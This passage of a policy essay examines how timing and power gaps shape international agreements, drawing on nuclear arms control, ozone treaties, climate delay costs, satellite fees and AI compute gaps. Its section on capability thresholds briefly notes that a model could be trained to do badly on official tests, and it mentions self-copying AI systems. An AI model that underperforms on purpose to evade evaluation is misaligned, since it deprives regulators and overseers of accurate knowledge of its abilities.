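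A plan like the 1988 one would be hard to extend to low orbits. A geostationary satellite stays over one region, so negotiators could match positions to countries. A satellite in low orbit passes over most of the world, and continuous service requires many satellites. Governments would instead have to reserve a share of the frequencies or of the room in each orbit.

Delay benefits the early launchers here, since existing users get priority and orbital space. Lagging states still have one source of leverage, because a company needs each government's permission to sell its service in that country. They can set terms for access to their customers, although a small market gives them little bargaining power.

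### Computing power and AI models

AI depends on specialised chips and on knowledge of how to train models. The gap in chips looks very different from the gap in models.

Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China, according to estimates collected in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, last updated in November 2026. That leaves roughly 18 percent for the rest of the world. The gap is wider when computing power is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025 and reports that it has fallen over time.

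The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also notes that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, which American rules generally allow. China therefore has access to more computing power than the ownership figure suggests.

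The gap in computing power between the United States and China would grow even if each country's share of the world's supply stayed constant. If the United States keeps receiving seven times as much as China, its absolute lead will double whenever the world's supply doubles.

American and Chinese models are much closer together in capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scored about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American.

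Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The report put the performance difference at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). There could still be a lag of several months, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

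The Chinese company Moonshot AI revived the argument in July 2026 with its Kimi K3 model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot published and ranked third in an independent index. These results put it close behind the leaders, but such comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that keeps its strongest model private has a longer lead than the figures suggest.

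A country with far fewer chips than the leader can still have models that are only slightly behind, as a rough calculation shows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls by a factor of about three each year, while the computation used in leading training runs grows about 4.5-fold. Suppose a follower has a seventh of the leader's computing power, uses it in the same way, and expands its training runs at that pace. Its effective training computation then grows 13.5-fold a year (3 × 4.5), so it reaches the leader's present level in about nine months. The observed lag of seven months is a little shorter, which may mean that Chinese companies have other ways to catch up or use their chips differently.

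A lagging developer can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need the stronger model's software or the chips that trained it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with its models. Distillation can bring a follower close to a leader cheaply, but it works less well for overtaking, since the follower is learning from what the leader has already done. A leader can make distillation harder by limiting access to its models, but it loses customers by doing so.

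### What export controls do to the gap

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The controls are meant to widen the gap in computing power, and they probably have. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

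In this forecast, China catches up in making memory but falls further behind in computing power per unit of memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories learn to make the fast memory that AI chips need. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying 11 by 9 gives an overall advantage of about 99 times in 2028.

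A policy change could quickly alter these figures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

The controls' effect on the gap in models is harder to determine. Chinese models have stayed within about a year of American ones under the controls, but might have caught up without them. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips, which could narrow the gap later. So far, waiting has increased the American lead in computing power but has not given either country a clear, lasting gain in models.

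### The rest of the world

Most other states have few AI chips and little control over who gets them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Governments with no AI industry can still use very good models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Such a government can therefore have access to models that are only months behind, even if it is much further behind in building its own.

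A state that uses AI but doesn't develop it can't threaten to withhold it in negotiations, and would lose access to new models if American and Chinese developers stopped publishing them. Delay may make such a state richer without giving it more influence over the rules.

### Does asymmetry fade with time?

Rabitz's theory assumes that capability gaps start wide and then narrow. The ratio of American to Soviet warheads fits this pattern well, and nuclear power fits it loosely. Rabitz points to 57 reactors under construction in 2024, some of them in newcomers such as Bangladesh and Turkey, but half of the existing reactors were still in three countries.

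Satellites fit Rabitz's premise only partly. Many more countries own one now than in 1976, but the arrival of huge constellations created a new gap. Multiple-warhead missiles similarly gave the United States a new advantage as the Soviet Union was catching up in the number of missiles. A technology that looks mature can change enough to create a new gap between states, so the premise works best for one generation of a technology at a time.

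AI computing power does not fit the premise so far. The technology is young and may yet spread, but one of the two leading states is deliberately preventing that. Governments can block some of the transfer and copying that the premise depends on.

States can still reach agreement when the gap between them is wide. Rabitz acknowledges that researchers on other subjects have long held that concentrated resources make cooperation easier, because a few strong states can set up rules and maintain them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example, since two superpowers wrote the first joint drafts and had the means to persuade others to join. If two countries hold about four-fifths of AI computing power, an agreement between them would cover most of it.

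### Bargaining while power shifts

Whether a gap is growing or shrinking can matter more than its size. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both would be better off settling on the likely result. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot credibly promise to be moderate once it is strong. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) developed this point, showing that large, rapid shifts in power can cause destructive fighting even when both sides know all the facts.

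Suppose two states divide 100 units of income a year for two years. A fight in the first year would give the winner everything in both years and cost each side 20. The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, so fighting now is worth

0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140.

If the leader waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 40 percent. A fight over the second year's income would then be worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the leader, so the rising state will offer no more than 20. Even if the rising state gives up all 100 units in the first year, the leader gets only 120 from peace, so it prefers to fight.

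Both states would do better with a deal that gave the leader 150 over the two years and the rising state 50, since the rising state can expect only 20 from a fight. But the leader would have to receive at least 50 of its share in the second year, when the rising state would no longer have a reason to concede so much. If the leader's chance of winning fell only to 70 percent, it could count on 50 in the second year, and peace would be possible. With these numbers, the deal fails if the leader's chance drops below 60 percent.

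The same reasoning applies in technology negotiations, though the leader usually has milder options than war, such as refusing to sell equipment or racing to extend its lead. American export controls make sense to someone who doubts that China would keep a promise of restraint after catching up. To China, the controls look like evidence that the United States wants to keep it weak, which makes American promises less credible too.

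A leader may also refuse terms it would accept at parity, because an equal ceiling makes it give up more than the follower. A freeze at existing levels, on the other hand, makes the follower's disadvantage permanent. This helps explain why the superpowers did not freeze their missiles in 1964 or stop multiple warheads in 1969. Waiting for better terms benefited the Soviet Union but gave the United States only a brief advantage.

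Parity does not guarantee restraint either. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972, when the United States still had almost twice as many warheads. The Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in 1978 and kept growing, reaching about 45,000 warheads in 1986, according to estimates reproduced by CNDP India. The large reductions followed Gorbachev's rise and the end of the Cold War, so political change seems to have mattered more than parity.

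For AI, it isn't clear whether the United States or China is the rising power. An American official looking at chips could expect a stronger position in two years, and so could a Chinese official looking at models or domestic memory production. If both expect their position to improve with time, both will ask for too much now, and at least one will later regret having waited.

Rapid progress could make the problem worse. MacAskill argues that AI able to do research might compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that agreements to share power afterwards are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. If progress were ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the present pace. If states expected this, the leader would have much less reason to share power once the acceleration had begun, and a follower would have a strong reason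 to seek an agreement, or to obstruct the leader, before then.

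## How much more does a late correction cost?

A state that gains bargaining power by waiting may still lose overall if the technology becomes harder or more expensive to correct. A late correction can involve repairing the harm a technology has done, replacing equipment and practices, and amending rules that people now defend. Delay affects these tasks differently, and some can become easier or less expensive.

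### Repair, replacement and amendment

Repair becomes more expensive with each year of delay if the harm accumulates. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The most common ones last roughly 50 to 100 years in the air, so each year's emissions added to the damage from earlier ones. Scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only around 2066, more than half a century after governments ended nearly all production. Aircraft noise stops when the aircraft lands, so even if a noise rule comes late, there is no accumulated noise to remove. Repair costs can fall over time if nature removes the harm or engineers find a cheaper repair method.

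Replacement costs depend on how much equipment is in use and how long it would otherwise have lasted. In the late 1980s, Americans owned more than $100 billion worth of equipment that used CFCs. Governments avoided the extreme expense of scrapping it all by phasing out the production of new CFCs while letting people keep their machines. Owners could service an old refrigerator with recycled or stored CFCs until it wore out. Replacement costs rise while sales of the old equipment grow, and fall as the equipment ages or substitutes become cheaper.

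Amending a rule becomes harder as more people depend on it. Satellite operators with priority in the ITU's register, for example, would lose a valuable right if governments reserved more frequencies for latecomers. But a rule's defenders can lose interest, as developing countries did with the 1982 seabed mining rules once large revenues looked distant.

The economic models below assume that governments can simply adopt a new policy. They leave out the cost of amending rules, so they probably understate the cost of delay where existing rules have powerful defenders.

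### The ozone layer without controls

*What would have happened to the ozone layer…?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates the harm that CFCs and similar chemicals could have done if governments had never regulated them and production had grown by 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years. Its computer model links the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds, so ozone loss can change the winds, which can then cause further loss.

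In the simulation, the world lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Severe ozone loss near the poles, which is now seasonal, lasted all year. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

In some places the damage came suddenly. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed constant until about 2053, then collapsed to almost nothing by 2058. Someone who had measured only that ozone until 2050 would have seen no reason to hurry.

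Newman and colleagues compared action with no action, so their result does not show how much harm a delay of ten or twenty years would have done. Governments would probably have reacted long before two-thirds of the ozone layer had gone. The simulation therefore shows how severe the damage could have become, but it overstates what governments gained by acting in the 1980s instead of the 1990s. It also does not estimate the harm in money.

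### Ten more years of emissions

To measure the cost of delay itself, researchers have to compare an early policy with a late one that aims at the same result. The US Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, collected such comparisons in *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014). The report argued for the Obama administration's climate policies, but its estimates of the cost of delay came from 16 modelling studies by other researchers.

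The studies contain 106 pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair meet the same climate target, usually a limit on greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, but governments start cutting emissions later in one of them. Climate damage is about the same in both, so the cost of delay is the difference in the cost of cutting emissions.

A late start costs more because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time. Suppose the world can emit another 1,000 billion tonnes before it reaches its limit, and now emits 40 billion tonnes a year. If it starts today and cuts emissions by the same amount each year, it has 50 years to reach zero. If it waits ten years, it has 600 billion tonnes left and must reach zero within 30 years. If it waits twenty, it has ten years, and owners would have to close many power stations and factories long before they wore out.

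The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that each decade of delay raised the cost of meeting a target by 41 percent on average, after accounting for how strict the target was and whether some countries started early. Other versions of the calculation gave 37 percent, 56 percent and, for the loosest targets, 24 percent. The increase does not compound, so a policy that costs 100 today would cost about 141 after ten years and 182 after twenty.

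The underlying results vary widely. In one of the studies, waiting from 2010 to 2020 raised the cost of a strict target by 50 to 700 percent, depending on the model, and waiting until 2030 made the target unreachable. The main analysis used only 58 of the 106 pairs. It excluded those in which delay raised costs by 400 percent or more or made the target impossible to meet, so 41 percent is probably too low for strict targets. In a few simulations delay saved money, which can happen because some models do not search for the cheapest policy.

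Governments that start late may also miss the target, and then climate damage adds to the cost. The Council of Economic Advisers used one leading model to calculate that warming of 3°C instead of 2°C would cost an extra 0.9 percent of world output every year. It stressed that such estimates are uncertain.

The 41 percent figure is also dated, since it comes from studies published between 2007 and 2014, and the costs of solar power and lithium-ion batteries each fell by about 85 percent between 2010 and 2019. Cheaper equipment reduces the cost of both early and late action, so a decade of delay may cost less in dollars than the models projected. But the percentage could have moved either way, because the world has also used up years of the emissions allowance assumed in the models.

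### A fee for satellites

Low orbits become more dangerous as satellites and debris build up. A company deciding whether to launch a satellite considers the risk to its own satellite, but not the risk it creates for everyone else's. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020), in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, modelled an annual charge that would make companies pay for the risk they impose on others.

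They fitted their model to data on satellites, debris and collision risk going back to 1957, and on the industry's revenues and costs from 2005 to 2015, then projected launches to 2040. Without a fee, companies keep launching as long as one more satellite looks profitable. With the right fee, they launch the number that maximizes the industry's total value. That fee starts at about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rises to about $235,000 in 2040, which is 11 percent of the average yearly profit from a satellite in 2015.

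In a model by Rao and colleagues, a fee that began in 2020 raised the industry's long-run value to about $3 trillion, from about $600 billion with no fee. Delaying the fee until 2025 cost about $300 billion in lost value by 2040, and delaying it until 2035 cost about $700 billion. Even the 2035 start gave up less than a third of the roughly $2.4 trillion gain, so late action in this model is much better than none.

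Removing debris later was a poor substitute for the fee. When Rao and colleagues assumed that half of all debris could be removed every year for free, the industry recovered at most 9.5 percent of the value it had lost. Companies responded to safer orbits by launching more satellites, which brought the risk back. In the worst case, free debris removal increased the loss by about 3 percent.

These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. The model assumes that half of all debris falls out of orbit each year, although debris above about 800 kilometres can stay up for centuries. It also assumes that pieces of debris never hit one another. Both assumptions probably make the model underestimate the cost of delay.

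The data also come from before companies launched thousands of satellites. A company with that many satellites bears more of the collision risk itself, so it may be more careful, but it might also deliberately impose risk on its competitors. Governments have not agreed on an international fee, so they have missed the 2025 start.

### Destroying America's chemical weapons

In the 1980s, Congress ordered the armed forces to destroy the country's chemical weapons by 30 September 1994. The Army first put the cost at about $1.7 billion and thought this could be wrong by up to 30 percent, according to *Cost Estimates for Demilitarization and Production* (1985), a report by GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's audits in 1991 and 1995 recorded how the estimate grew.

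| Date of estimate | Total cost | Completion date |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | September 1994 |
| 1988 | $3.1 billion | April 1997 |
| 1995 | $11.9 billion | April 2004 |
| Outcome | About $40 billion to $42 billion | July 2023 |

GAO reported that the estimate reached $15 billion in 1998 and $24 billion in 2001. Workers destroyed the last rocket on 7 July 2023. The Salt Lake Tribune's *U.S. is destroying the last of its once-vast chemical weapons arsenal* (2023) put the final cost at close to $42 billion, while Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) quoted an outside expert's estimate of around $40 billion. Neither total comes from an audit. Pentagon news carried by Joint Base San Antonio said that closing the plants safely would take two more years and another $2.5 billion.

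The job took nearly 38 years instead of nine and cost roughly 24 times the first estimate. Inflation explains only a small part of the extra cost. American consumer prices nearly tripled between 1985 and 2023, so the first estimate comes to less than $5 billion in 2023 prices.

The main obstacle was disagreement over how to destroy the weapons. The Army had once planned to sink them aboard old ships, but the public was furious. It then proposed to burn them in large incinerators, but people living nearby feared toxic smoke. In 1997, GAO reported that work had slowed because the Defense Department and the affected states and communities could not agree on a method.

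In 1996, Congress told the Department of Defense to find at least two alternatives to burning chemical weapons. The Army still burned a large part of the stockpile, but campaigners blocked incinerators in four states. Two of these, Colorado and Kentucky, held the last tenth of the stockpile. The Colorado plant used robots to drain the shells and bacteria to break down the diluted mustard agent. The department's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022) put the cost of the two sites at $14.3 billion, about a third of the programme's total.

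Changing the deadline was much easier than agreeing on a method. The Department of Defense's *Chemical Agents and Munitions Destruction, Defense* (2014) lists extensions by Congress to 1997, 1999 and 2004. The Chemical Weapons Convention then set a deadline of 2007, which its members extended to 2012, and the United States missed that too. The convention also banned some cheap methods, namely burying the weapons, dumping them at sea and burning them in open pits.

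Much of the overrun may reflect a bad first estimate rather than delay. The final bill also includes precautions that the Army had not expected to need. Sinking the weapons around 1970 would have been far cheaper for the Army, but only because it would have left the poison in the sea.

Some of the extra cost did come from lateness. By 2022, some of the old rockets in Kentucky had deteriorated so much that they were too risky to process in the main plant, and the Department of Defense had to plan another way to take them apart. The United States also had to guard and maintain the weapons for decades. Nobody has separated these costs from the rest. Never building the weapons would have avoided all of the costs, just as an early ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles might have spared the superpowers from having to dismantle those missiles.

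### When substitutes become cheaper

The CFC phaseout is the best-known evidence that a correction can cost less than people expect. In the mid-1980s, chemical producers warned that good substitutes would be expensive and take years to develop. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that halving CFC production would cost about $3.50 per kilogram. By 1993, the government planned to end production altogether by 1996, yet the estimated cost had fallen by about a third.

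Some companies even saved money by giving up CFCs. Electronics manufacturers had used them to clean circuit boards, but found they could use water-based cleaners instead or solder the boards in a way that needed no cleaning. The Canadian company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million on new equipment and saved about $4 million on chemicals and waste disposal.

Whether falling costs favour waiting depends on why they fall. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, studied substitutes in the 1970s and cut back the work around 1980, when it no longer expected strict regulation. It resumed the work in 1986 as international controls became more likely. If governments had waited another ten years, the cheap substitutes might have arrived later too.

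The Council of Economic Advisers makes the same argument about low-carbon technology. Companies have little reason to invest in cleaner products unless they expect a market for them, and many cost savings come only with experience making them. Solar panels became cheap largely because governments subsidised them while manufacturers learned to produce them on a huge scale.

Other improvements happen without a rule to prompt them. The superpowers developed spy satellites to watch each other's forces, and by the 1970s the satellites also made limits on missiles much easier to check. Governments that waited for this technology did not have to create a market for it.

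Acting early can also commit people to a poor method. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut back HFCs as well, so some companies had to change their equipment twice. The first change was still an improvement, because CFCs destroy ozone and warm the climate even more. Governments could have reduced the cost of the second change by checking the substitutes for other kinds of harm before companies built factories for them.

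### What makes delay expensive

Suppose a country has 1,000 polluting machines and will eventually have to replace them all, at a cost of $1,000 each today. Each year, the number of machines grows by 5 percent and the price of the substitute falls by 10 percent. After a year, the country has to replace 1,050 machines at $900 each, for a total of $945,000, so waiting has saved it $55,000.

The country also has to count the harm done during the year. If each machine causes $30 of lasting damage, the total is $30,000, and waiting still saves $25,000 overall. If each causes $80 of damage, waiting costs the country $25,000 overall.

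Now suppose companies will improve the substitute only if they expect a rule. If the government waits, the price stays at $1,000 and the replacement bill rises by $50,000. Waiting then loses $80,000, even if the damage is only $30 per machine.

How long the equipment lasts also matters. If a machine lasts three years, the government can exempt existing machines from its rule, since they will all be gone within three years. A coal power station can run for 40 years or more, so each additional one commits the country either to decades of emissions or to closing the station early at a loss.

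Delay is therefore most expensive when harm accumulates, equipment lasts a long time and nobody is developing a substitute. It can save money when harm fades quickly, equipment wears out soon and substitutes are improving anyway. Many technologies mix these features, so whether delay raises or lowers the total cost depends on the size of each effect.

For this reason, a figure such as 41 percent per decade is not a reliable guide to the cost of delay for another technology. That estimate depends on how long carbon dioxide stays in the air, how quickly countries can replace their energy systems and how strict the target is. The satellite estimates depend on competition for crowded orbits. The chemical weapons bill reflects the danger of taking old explosives apart near people's homes.

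Deep-sea mining, by contrast, has few machines to replace, so stopping the industry now would cost little in equipment. But nodules grow only a few millimetres in a million years, so nobody could restore them, or the animals that live on them, once companies had removed them. The argument for acting early therefore rests almost entirely on preventing irreversible harm.

Software is usually easy to replace, so many late corrections take little effort. A company can withdraw an AI model within hours if the model runs only on its own computers. But if the company has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. The difficulty of correcting a mistake can therefore jump on the day the weights are released, instead of rising by a steady percentage each year.

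## How can an agreement be designed when the right moment is unknown?

Governments rarely know when a technology will become hard to correct, or whether a rule they write today will still make sense in ten years. They can limit the harm from a wrong guess by making the agreement easy to change. Most ordinary treaties already have terms that do this.

### Treaties that end on purpose

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that a temporary agreement can be more reliable than a permanent one. A government that fears unpredictable results may refuse to sign a permanent agreement, or may sign and later break it. If the agreement lasts only a few years, a government that is doing badly under it can wait to renegotiate instead of breaking it.

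Suppose two states each gain 5 a year from an agreement. In five years, a new technology will raise one state's gain to 14 a year and leave the other losing 4, but neither knows which will benefit. Each still expects an average gain of 5 (half of 14 minus half of 4), so a government that cares only about averages would accept a permanent agreement. A more cautious government might not, and the state that ended up losing 4 would have a reason to break it. With a five-year term, the two could divide the gains again, but they would have to hold another negotiation. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos predicts that states will use fixed terms more when uncertainty is high and they dislike risk, and less when fixed terms are burdensome.

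Coffee exporters faced this problem in 1962, when they negotiated quotas to raise and stabilise the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while several African countries expected their own production to grow quickly. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the dispute would have been intractable without a time limit. The exporters accepted temporary quotas and changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the last.

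Koremenos tested the argument on 234 agreements, chosen at random from the United Nations' treaty collection and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of researchers judged what problems each agreement faced, and another recorded its terms. About 60 percent faced high uncertainty, meaning that events could greatly change who gained, or that nobody knew how the agreement would work in practice. One example in the working paper *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) is a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the strait that separates them. Neither country knew how much waste the water could absorb or, therefore, what compliance would cost.

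The typical agreement in the sample has a fixed term. In a later book with the same title, Koremenos (2016) reports fixed terms in just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of economic ones. Some agreements also have an escape clause, which lets a state suspend a duty without leaving, or a withdrawal clause, which lets it leave, usually after giving notice. In the book's chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), Koremenos finds escape clauses in 19 percent of the agreements and withdrawal clauses in 70 percent. Only 13 of the agreements have no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no time limit.

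Fixed terms may also speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without fixed terms took twice as long to negotiate. Governments have less reason to fight over provisions that will soon expire, though they may also choose fixed terms for subjects that were already easier to negotiate.

These data show which terms governments choose, but not whether flexible agreements work better. Governments may also choose terms out of habit. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the laws and institutions already in place strongly affect the duration states choose for a new agreement.

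### How the ozone treaties began

The ozone treaties are the best-known example of weak rules that quickly became strong. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. One chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland based this on laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet observed the damage.

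The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. The European Community instead stopped its members from adding capacity to make the main CFCs, and cut their use in spray cans by 30 percent. When international talks began in 1982, each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home, so its proposal would have cost it little and the other side more.

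Governments could not agree on limits for CFCs, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set none. It was a framework convention, which creates general duties and a procedure for adding specific ones later. Its members promised to cooperate on research and exchange information. The convention entered into force on 22 September 1988, according to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1988). Governments had signed the first protocol under it a year earlier.

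In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. This "ozone hole" made the problem vivid, but governments had already agreed in Vienna to resume talks on a protocol. Scientists also had not yet shown that CFCs caused the hole, and research aircraft were still collecting the decisive evidence over Antarctica when the negotiations ended. The hole probably added urgency, but it doesn't explain why governments were negotiating.

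### From a 50 percent cut to a ban

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries promised to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then cut it by half over about a decade. They also promised to freeze their use of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years.

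Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up. But governments had agreed to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterward, using reports from panels of scientists and engineers. They could tighten the limits through a procedure called adjustment.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol does not need ratification. The rule, quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, makes the decision binding on all parties and normally brings it into force six months after they receive official notice. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 rule, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption. Under a change agreed in 1990, it must instead include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.

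Governments used the procedure twice in five years to tighten the limits on the original CFCs. The table shows the limits for industrial countries, with cuts measured from 1986 levels.

| Meeting | Intermediate cuts | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20 percent from mid-1993 | 50 percent cut from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 percent from 1995, 85 percent from 1997 | Phase-out from 2000 |
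| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 percent from 1994 | Phase-out from 1996 |

The phase-out allowed small exemptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries halved their use by 2005 and ended it in 2010.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Amendments can therefore take much longer than adjustments to apply to every party. Parties adopted a set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most took effect for every party on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs in October 2016, but Pakistan, Azerbaijan and Malta ratified it only in late 2025, according to the Dutch government's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

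### Why the ozone design worked

The adjustment procedure let governments sign before they agreed on how far to go. Countries that thought 50 percent was too little could expect another chance in 1990, and those that thought it was too much could wait for better evidence. The technical panels then told governments which uses already had substitutes. The procedure resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, which a regulator revises as evidence arrives, except that many governments had to agree on each revision.

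The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave countries a reason to join. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, later, sell CFCs to them. The export ban threatened the supply of countries that did not make their own, and the import ban reduced the advantage a company could gain by moving its factory to a non-member country.

China and India had large populations, few refrigerators and little reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990, governments created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years and could grow to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member eventually joined.

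The CFC industry was also unusually suited to this kind of agreement. Fairly few companies made most CFCs, and governments could calculate a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Several of the largest producers expected to sell the substitutes, so they had less reason to resist tighter limits than an oil company has to resist a ban on oil.

Governments have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so the procedure seems to have helped mainly by avoiding ratification rather than by forcing unwilling countries to comply. It worked less smoothly when users disliked the alternatives. Industrial countries were supposed to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, but American strawberry growers received exemptions for more than a decade.

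Rabitz's theory suggests that later rules will keep most of the content of earlier, weaker ones. The later ozone rules did not, because negotiators had made the rules easy to change and substitutes for the regulated chemicals improved. But this is only one case, and an adjustment procedure can't create cheap substitutes or make governments willing to use it.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

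A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless governments renew it. It suits detailed limits on an immature technology, because the knowledge behind them may become outdated. It can also reassure states that fear permanent inequality, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's original 25-year term did.

The weakness of a fixed end date is that everyone can prepare for it. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI developers who expect a limit to lapse could spend its final years getting ready to expand. Japan did something similar with battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which ran until the end of 1936 and let any member end it then by giving two years' notice. When Japan gave notice in December 1934, its navy was already designing the *Yamato*, a battleship about twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. It began building the ship in 1937.

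An expiry date also gives power to any state that wants the rule to end, because that state only has to refuse renewal. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed a single extension of up to five years. The two countries used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in 2026 without a replacement.

A scheduled review avoids this problem by keeping the rule in force while governments reconsider it. The review needs a date that will arrive, unlike the seabed review, which was due 15 years after commercial mining began. Governments also need a way to act on what they learn. The Montreal Protocol's reviews could lead directly to new limits, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty's conferences have mostly produced statements, and recent ones have produced none. Members may also fail to do the preparatory work. Finke notes that new climate plans under the Paris Agreement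 were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September.

### Duties that begin at a threshold

Governments can also tie a duty to what a technology can do instead of to a date. For example, they could agree that nobody may release an AI system that can copy itself to other computers unless inspectors have tested it. They would not need to predict when such a system will exist, and the duty would impose little burden until then.

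Countries that base an agreement on a threshold would need to agree on how to measure it. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from vibrations in the ground. The American government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations in the 1980s, but many seismologists thought the American method overestimated Soviet explosions because it didn't properly account for differences in the rock. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better measurements.

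Measuring an AI system's abilities is harder. Finke considers limits on systems that could copy themselves, do a large share of today's mental work or carry out cyberattacks at a given level. Nobody has a definition of these abilities that a determined developer couldn't evade. A company might train a model to do badly on the official test, or sell a slightly weaker model that customers could easily improve.

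Computing power is easier to count, but it becomes a worse guide to capability over time. Suppose governments limit training runs to 100 units of computing power. If the amount needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as the estimates cited by MacAskill suggest, after two years a developer could use 100 units to build a model that would once have required 900. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability constant, so a computing threshold needs something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure.

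### Texts drafted before a crisis

When a policy window could open suddenly, governments can prepare a treaty in advance. Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements for an AI crisis. Governments would settle the main duties, the wording and how to carry out the agreement beforehand, but could add or remove parts to suit the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce it where possible. Governments could also agree in advance on "red lines" that would trigger particular steps. For example, evidence that someone had used AI to design a biological weapon might require governments to share what they knew about the threat.

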